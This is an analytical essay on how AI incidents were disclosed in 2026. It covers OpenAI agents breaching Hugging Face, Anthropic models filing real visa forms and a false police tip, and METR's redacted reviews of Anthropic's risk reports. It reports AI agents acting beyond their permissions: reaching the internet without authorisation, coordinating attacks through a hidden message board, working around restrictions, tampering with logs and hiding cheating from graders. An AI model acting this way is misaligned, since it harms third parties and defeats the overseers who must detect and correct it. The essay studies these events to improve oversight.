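| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
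| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that an intruder had administrator control of a shared server | OpenAI took the server offline, told the software's vendor on 6 July and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |

This resembles the invented case in which colleagues had closed two earlier alerts as false alarms. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders dealing with the next incident eight days later did not. The detail was lost between teams inside the company, before anyone had drafted a report for outsiders. In a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI blamed weaknesses in how it had escalated early signs. It has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate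 a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

It was probably reasonable to leave out the late May observation in July, since OpenAI was two days into its investigation and may not have found the connection. Leaving out the 5 July incident is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had opened a formal security incident and told the vendor. One sentence about it would have let readers ask five weeks earlier why the tests had resumed.

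OpenAI's account still has gaps. It names JFrog, the software vendor, and Modal, a cloud platform whose customer's application the agents took over. But it refers to another affected service only as "Organization 1", so outsiders cannot ask that service what it saw. OpenAI also does not say whom the team told in late May or why nobody acted. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing.

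### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let three outside researchers onto its premises for a combined six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as the technical report.

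The investigators told the public how large the incident was, which OpenAI's July announcements had not done. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had used the message board. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, cites the investigators' further findings that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, wrote that agents had also tried to tamper with logs.

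OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and Greenblatt also says OpenAI defined those dates as the period in scope. The version on Redwood Research's website (2026) gives a wider window, from 26 June to 13 July. Both windows leave out the late May warning and everything OpenAI did after the alert of 19 July. The investigators could therefore report a great deal about how the agents behaved, but readers must rely on OpenAI's own account of how its staff behaved, which is what a regulator would most need to check.

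The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues proposed, but it covers only what OpenAI removed from the report, not what the investigators would have found in May.

Commenters on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out other limits. The investigators had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity, so they could not rerun it under changed conditions to test explanations. They also relied on AI models to analyse the transcripts, and one of those models had taken part in the attack. One commenter noted, to OpenAI's credit, that it let the team return twice for more information after the access it first granted proved insufficient. But this also means OpenAI decided each time how much more the investigators would learn.

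### What governments were told

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, and EU law keeps such notices largely confidential. In the technical report's account of its initial response, OpenAI lists Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and the two research groups, but no regulator. The public can't learn from the report what European officials were told or when.

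California officials considered the event below the state's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state's first annual report on AI incidents could therefore omit the best-known AI incident of the year. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, argues that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's broader bill, instead of vetoing it.

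OpenAI lobbied against the narrower law in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. One expert suggested that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Both motives are plausible, and the proposal would address a real gap whichever is stronger.

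OpenAI then disclosed six more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In July the company had written that its review found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, and had mentioned "a few accounts" that models accessed during other tests. The July statement may well have been accurate, but knowing that no other incident was as severe gives readers little idea of how many lesser ones there were.

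California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). In the lawsuit, California blames the hack on a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

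An attorney general can subpoena a company's records, a power that the state's emergency services office lacks. But OpenAI had already published every warning sign in the table above by the end of August, before the state sued. A court case could reveal the internal messages from late May, the names of those who read them, and the reasons for resuming the tests.

The lawsuit may also make other companies less candid. OpenAI's admission that it missed early signals could help show that a breach was foreseeable. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, warns that a frank report can help a plaintiff or a prosecutor as much as it helps engineers prevent the next incident. A company that saw OpenAI publish its mistakes in August and face a lawsuit in November might reasonably have its lawyers trim its own next report.

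### Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluations and announced on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports.

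Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation, which made the attacks look like an honest mistake. In a September reassessment, Anthropic described editing one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of causing real harm. Anthropic released that transcript so that others could check the analysis. Few companies release any part of a raw record. If a law had required only a single early report, regulators might have kept the simulation theory on file as the cause.

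The next disclosure, on 9 October, covered actions that Anthropic considered much less severe. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI misbehaviour, gives a detailed account. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a police tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

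The police supplied much of what the public knows about this event. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported the department's account that the tip arrived on 18 July, that the department's system flagged it as spam, and that it never reached the centre that vets tips. Anthropic discovered the event on 28 September and alerted the department on 7 October. Anthropic's report dates the alert to 8 October, a difference that hardly matters here but would under a 24-hour reporting rule.

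The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They found no sign of a breach, but insisted that it was no less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a murder. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the event and another nine to tell the police, for a total of 81. Hoefer points out that the case involves several different time periods. The distinction matters when designing reporting rules, because most deadlines start when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic's nine-day delay would have met California's 15-day limit, which would not have counted the 72 days before it.

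Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. The review was a weak reason to wait in this case, since the false tip was a few sentences long and the police could have judged it without knowing why the model wrote it. But Anthropic was reviewing many cases at once and may have wanted to check its facts before contacting several public bodies.

The 20 visa applications came from a different test. Hoefer explains that Anthropic had set a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on a live State Department website. The department said that its systems were never compromised, and it processed none of the applications. The total leaves out the timing, which matters because one application was submitted in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI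 Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If Anthropic had caught the first, it would have had about three months to prevent the rest.

In other cases in the report, models exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that an agency charged for. Anthropic judged that the cases had done little harm outside the company, and it knew of none that touched customer data. It attributed most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task, and warned that its view might change with further analysis. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

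Anthropic did not name the government agencies, citing security and the organisations' own requests. These are good reasons, particularly where a flaw may still need fixing, but the omission left room for confusion. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic briefed the White House about the cases, while The Straits Times lists the White House among the organisations affected. Someone who reads only the news can't tell whether a model interfered with a White House website or a journalist misread a sentence about a briefing.

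A company's search can also miss incidents that it wasn't designed to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over recent evaluations to look for models that had escaped their test environments and for staff mistakes in setting those environments up. This search would miss the false tip, because that test used live web pages from the start and the model had nothing to escape from. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification.

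### The federal response

The visa forms involved the federal government directly, and it reacted within days. President Trump had created a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. It demanded that companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the task force also told companies to cooperate with law enforcement and called disclosure "not optional".

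A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how laboratories should report breaches, hacks and similar events to the federal government. The government had demanded immediate reports before it settled how companies should make them, so a company that wanted to comply in early October had to decide for itself what counted as an incident and what to include.

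The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance that answers some of these questions. According to Hoefer, its central term is the "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent does something significant without instructions and thereby undermines rules or safeguards that its operator set up to keep it within its task or under human supervision. An event can count even if nobody outside the company is harmed, but it does not count if an attacker steered the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page.

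The guidance also defines a control near miss, as an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It sets up channels through which companies can share both kinds of event with the three agencies. Companies should:

- preserve evidence and keep logs that nobody can easily alter;
- reconstruct what the agents did;
- analyse the root cause and write an after-action report;
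- strengthen controls before restarting the system.

This definition would have covered the OpenAI case much earlier than California's. The unauthorised internet access in late May looks like a control incident, or at least a near miss, although it had harmed no outsider. A report at that point would have reached the government more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit the definition too. The false tip is less clear because Anthropic had not told the model to avoid submitting forms, so a lawyer could argue that the model compromised no control.

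The practices are voluntary, however. The task force's demand covers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), while the guidance covers agents that cross a boundary on their own, so a company could follow one and neglect the other. Michael's process may combine the two, and it will also have to settle who may read the reports. If only defence and security officials see them, the government will know more about AI incidents, but Congress and the public may know no more than before.

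Confidential reports could still be useful, since the federal practices call for the root cause and the sequence of events, which California's form does not. But someone outside the executive branch would need to check that officials act on what they receive.

### Events that never enter any record

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that never enter official statistics because nobody noticed or reported them. AI incidents also have a dark figure. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents from public records, and they warn that the sample includes only incidents that were disclosed. They use it to test whether theories of deviance fit the cases, not to estimate how often such incidents happen.

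Companies failed to discover some of the missing events. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, observe that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The speed suggests that the evidence was already in stored transcripts. OpenAI likewise found its agents' earlier cheating by reviewing millions of past runs with better monitors. Companies that keep their logs can therefore find incidents months later, some of which would stay unknown forever if the logs were deleted.

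Companies know about other events but don't volunteer the information. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies by guessing during a security test. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a September report in The Verge. Google says the model stopped each time. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's AI law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they propose making reporting less burdensome.

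The agents can also damage the evidence. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the test's grader. If such an attempt succeeds, the information is lost before any human reads it, and no reporting duty can recover it. Anthropic reported no attempts at concealment in the four incidents it reassessed.

Independent researchers have found some of what the companies missed. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite work by Cable and colleagues at an independent laboratory, who found that agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks were probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March, two months before the first event in OpenAI's chronology. They also cite tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which agents deliberately given internet access took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).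 Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts. The figures are not comparable, since the institute was running difficult cybersecurity tests and Anthropic was searching an archive, but they show how much a count depends on where people look and what they look for.

All these sources concern a few companies' models in settings where someone could observe them. Matias and Zhang point out that developers are much less likely to observe incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By early 2026, people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools. When one of these tools submits a false form, there may be no developer with a transcript to search, and the police may see only spam.

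Outsiders could in principle estimate the dark figure with a method that ecologists use to count animals, called capture–recapture. It needs two independent lists of the same kind of event. Suppose that developers' records contain 20 incidents, that reports from affected organisations contain 10, and that four incidents appear on both. The developers have then caught four of the ten that others noticed, or 40%. If they catch 40% of all incidents, the true total is about

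20 × 10 / 4 = 50

The two lists together contain 26 different incidents, so about 24 are missing from both. The real number is probably higher, because dramatic breaches are more likely than minor ones to appear on both lists, which makes the developers' coverage look better than it is.

The calculation depends on matching incidents between the lists, which requires dates, places and the names of the systems involved. The Hugging Face case shows this is possible, since OpenAI and its victim recognised a common event from shared credentials and a server address. De-identification removes these details. An analyst who has only the two totals, 20 and 10, can't tell whether they describe 20 incidents or 30, and has no basis for estimating how many were on neither list.

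## Anthropic's risk report and its outside reviewers

Outsiders can't usually compare what a company published in a capability report with what it knew, because there is rarely a victim who can give a second account, as there often is after an incident. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an exception because METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated OpenAI's agents, read both the private and public versions, and some of the difference between them is now public.

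Anthropic uses its risk reports to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, also covers unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that one of these, "Model 2", appeared more powerful than Mythos, then Anthropic's top model, and that the company had no plan to release it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

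The report also covers automated research and development, the use of AI to build better AI. If each model helps its developers build the next one sooner, models could improve faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic therefore has a threshold meant to give early warning. SiliconANGLE reports that the company thinks trouble may start at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

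### Just under two

In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and said it was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that progress on one leading indicator had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

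The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but also with a speed-up of 1.2, which would worry a regulator far less. A figure of 1.97 is also so close to the threshold that a small measurement error could put the true value on the other side. METR suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called the result roughly two.

The entropy formula from the first section gives a sense of the loss. Suppose Anthropic's staff privately saw a 40% chance that the speed-up already exceeded two (an invented figure, chosen because they thought their estimate more likely too high). Their doubt about the answer would be

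−0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 = 0.97 bits

which is nearly as much as a coin toss. Someone who took "not yet" at face value would have had no doubt at all. Readers could therefore end up more certain than the people who had the data. The remark about lower confidence helps a little, but it gives no idea of how close the estimate was.

In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). On 10 November,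 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report, so anyone comparing its reports has to check whether "not met" refers to the same test in each.

It is hard to see how the missing estimate would have helped a competitor, since a number just under two doesn't show how to reach it. Anthropic could have removed non-public information from METR's reviews, so it presumably had no strong objection to the estimate becoming public by November. Perhaps someone in August shortened a hedged passage for a general audience. METR's review came out 83 days after the public report. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old rate, they made about as much progress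 in that time as they would previously have made in five and a half months.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a much larger investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, studied the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

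This was more access than METR had expected, according to Brinsa, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so its evidence consisted of Anthropic's measurements and Anthropic employees' accounts. METR could have spotted a badly designed test from the documents but could not have rerun it.

The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A task is well-specified if someone can state it clearly and grade the result. Much of research is not well-specified, because a scientist also has to decide what to try next. Most but not all of the team supported the conclusion.

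Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025, and the result depended heavily on the assumptions.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
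| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models belong in the analysis. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

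Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept improving at the old pace. The scores of internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Whether the pace has changed for good affects forecasts. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. If the extra 9 points came from a single jump, the total gain after another year will be 29 points, but if the rate has changed for good, it will be 38. Looking only at released models filters out data that would help someone choose between these forecasts. METR could place an unreleased model on the timeline by the date most Anthropic employees got access to it.

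METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. By October 2026 it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this.

That 80% affects whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the rate by 1.8. Progress from all causes would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI's share amounted to a doubling. But METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when AI was already giving researchers some help, so a comparison with a time before any such help would make AI's contribution look larger. The estimates are too rough for either point to settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold,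 but an outsider can't raise these points without details of both the baseline and the threshold.

The interviews show why publishing raw data alone would not always help readers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if staff work faster, an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for a training run, and it may then fail. A legislator who found the figure of twelve among internal documents could badly misread it, whereas METR's report puts it in context.

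Some well-informed people had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment, in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5.

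### What METR could not print

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and to state whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. At the top of the page, METR wrote that Anthropic had let it share its highest-level conclusions freely but had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, which matters because METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would stop it.

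METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and notes in the body of the report cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. This is better than redacting without notice, because readers know roughly where the gaps are and can ask Anthropic about them. But METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

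Describing evidence that readers can't see works best when its meaning is obvious, as with a pressure gauge reading within limits. But much of METR's evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion, and nobody outside can find out. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

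Cotra had made a broader version of this argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writing for herself and not for METR. She argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies because the science of loss-of-control risk is so young. Companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can sign off a client's accounts and keep the ledgers private because everyone knows what the signature means, but an AI evaluator's signature has no agreed meaning yet, and other researchers need the evidence to develop one.

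Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he would accept them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the investigation. That is fair for this report, since a confident conclusion from a well-informed evaluator is more useful than a guess published in full. Cotra's argument applies more to later reports, because the field will learn little about which conclusions to trust if evaluators keep publishing them without evidence.

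The report's remaining figures also lost detail as other people repeated them. METR had said it would not be surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, which was a loose statement of its uncertainty. Mowshowitz's summary called this a confidence interval, which sounds like the result of a statistical calculation. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) seems to have turned it into a forecast, reporting a warning that the pace could accelerate further by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Someone who multiplied that by the existing doubling would expect progress at up to six times the old rate. No company redacted anything at this stage, and readers can correct the mistake because METR's wording is public, but they could not do the same for a summary of the redacted evidence.

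### How the terms changed

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year by then, on terms that varied a good deal. The earliest of these reviews gave readers the most help with redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the report both with and without its redactions and asked METR to comment publicly on the difference. METR judged four things:

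- scope, or what kind of material Anthropic had removed and how much;
- justification, or whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public;
- balance, or whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's interests fairly against society's interest in transparency;
- materiality, or whether anything missing affected METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew the rest of the text was intact. METR concluded that the reasons for the redactions were sound and the balance reasonable.

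The material part of the missing information concerned differences between Anthropic's models, which METR needed to know to accept that conclusions about Claude Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information instead of deleting it. The final public version disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which measures how much computing an older set of algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. Readers didn't get the number, but they learned that METR had found it adequate.

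Even this review had gaps. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and could publish the questions but not the answers. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, while the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. Much of the reduction came from Anthropic fixing its report or answering METR's points. Those are proper results of a review, but they meant that the public saw the argument after its weakest parts had been repaired.

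METR (2026) used the same four criteria in March 2026 for a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, after reading five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In May, METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redaction, but METR found that the section relied substantially on evidence that had never been in the report, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey whose results Anthropic only summarised. This exposed a weakness in the approach, which covers only material removed from a report. METR did not examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

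The February section had the fewest redacted passages so far, but readers could check much less of it. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions. A rule that requires companies to mark and justify redactions has a loophole if they can leave the evidence out of the document instead.

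Anthropic had the most formal power over the October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publishing. The reviewers worked only from the internal August report and called their review relatively lightweight.

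Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This difference between the two versions is more serious than the one over the factor of two, because the public evidence made a safeguard look better than it was. Readers learned of the problem only because METR had seen the examples and Anthropic let it publish its opinion.

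Anthropic deserves credit for that. But a veto makes the published reviews hard to interpret as a group, because outsiders would not see any that a company had blocked. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also soften a criticism without being asked. METR said it expected different terms in future.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would therefore examine the material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Three weeks later, METR shared its conclusions but could not share most of its best evidence.

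| Review | What METR read | What readers could not see | What METR told them about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Both versions of the report, internal documents, staff answers | Small, marked passages, and the checklist answers | Its view on scope, justification, balance and materiality |
| May 2026 | The public report and some non-public evidence | Internal tests, monitoring and full survey data | That the report relied on them, but not whether leaving them out was appropriate |
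| October 2026 | The internal report only | Examples behind some of METR's criticism | That Anthropic had a veto and removed nothing from the review |
| November 2026 | The private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Which important evidence it could and could not discuss |

Anthropic removed nothing from METR's text under the strictest terms and a great deal under looser ones, probably because the reviewers had different access. The October reviewers had one document and wrote mostly about its arguments, whereas the November team had figures on training and compute that a competitor would want. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, and companies should not be able to score better by showing evaluators less.

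In both October 2025 and November 2026, METR told readers which missing information mattered. In 2025 it also gave an opinion on whether Anthropic was right to remove that information. In 2026, as Brinsa notes, METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. The redactions were much more extensive by then, so readers would have benefited far more from an independent opinion.

### One report on four companies

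METR has also combined evidence from several developers, which few organisations can do. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of rogue deployment, in which a company's internal AI agents start operating outside its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

An evaluator that works with four companies can see whether a weakness is common to the industry or specific to one developer. A company can't learn this from its own logs. Taking part may also be easier for a company when three others are doing so, because it doesn't have to face the publicity alone.

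In a single statement covering all four companies, METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company redacted anything else that was important to METR's conclusions. This is reassuring about the conclusions, but it doesn't tell readers which company withheld the most. "Important to our conclusions" is also a weaker test when a conclusion covers a group. Suppose monitors at three companies catch 95% of serious misbehaviour and the monitor at the fourth catches 60%. If the fourth company redacted its figure, it would still be true that leading companies' monitors catch most misbehaviour, but the missing figure would matter more than the other three to a regulator deciding where to send an inspector. METR may have noted any such case in the text, but a separate statement for each company would still be clearer and would reveal little.

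Participation was voluntary, and the four participants did not include xAI, one of the two publicly known frontier developers under California's law in January 2026. A voluntary report may well miss the developers outsiders would most want to know about. The report also covered a month that ended well before the year's best-known agent incidents, so readers who used it in the summer to judge the risk from current agents would have been relying on evidence about older ones.

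### Parliament asks for the full text

Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, explained further on X, in a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made its work harder to check, but he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

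The safety argument for these redactions is better than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because if very rapid AI progress is dangerous, a description of how to speed it up is dangerous too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, so an outsider can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

The argument is weaker when the reader would keep the information secret, and a UK parliamentary committee soon tested it. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the complete report by 4 December. According to Faisal, the alternative was for the company to explain, for each redaction, why it had removed the evidence.

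On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. White gave one reason for all the redactions together, so the committee did not get the itemised explanation either. An itemised list would have been a sensible compromise, since it might have shown whether a few passages contained most of the sensitive material.

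The committee replied the same day under the same title. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not rule out giving it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

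That last charge goes a little too far, given that Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to publish an uncomfortable conclusion. Byrne's narrower point is hard to answer. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to one outside organisation that it trusted to keep it private, so its objection must be to the committee in particular or to the growing number of readers. Either objection could be reasonable, because every additional reader makes a leak more likely and MPs are not security specialists. But White makes neither argument in the letter, and explains only why it would be dangerous for rivals to learn the details, not how a confidential copy would reach them.

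The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Lawmakers could then ask for the full report and whatever else the company knows about the acceleration.

Legislators who got the unredacted text would still struggle to interpret it, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what much of the evidence meant. The legislators would need technical advisers whom Anthropic was also willing to trust. But with the evidence, they could ask METR why it preferred one interpretation to another, and ask a second expert whether the answer was convincing.

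## Industry bodies between companies and regulators: nuclear power and frontier AI

METR gained access to Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to each review separately. Companies can also set up a permanent industry body that collects reports from all of them under rules they agreed on in advance. American nuclear utilities have had one since 1979. Frontier AI developers founded theirs, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and it names nuclear energy among the industries that AI can learn from. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't support every conclusion the Forum wants to draw from it.

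### What INPO collects

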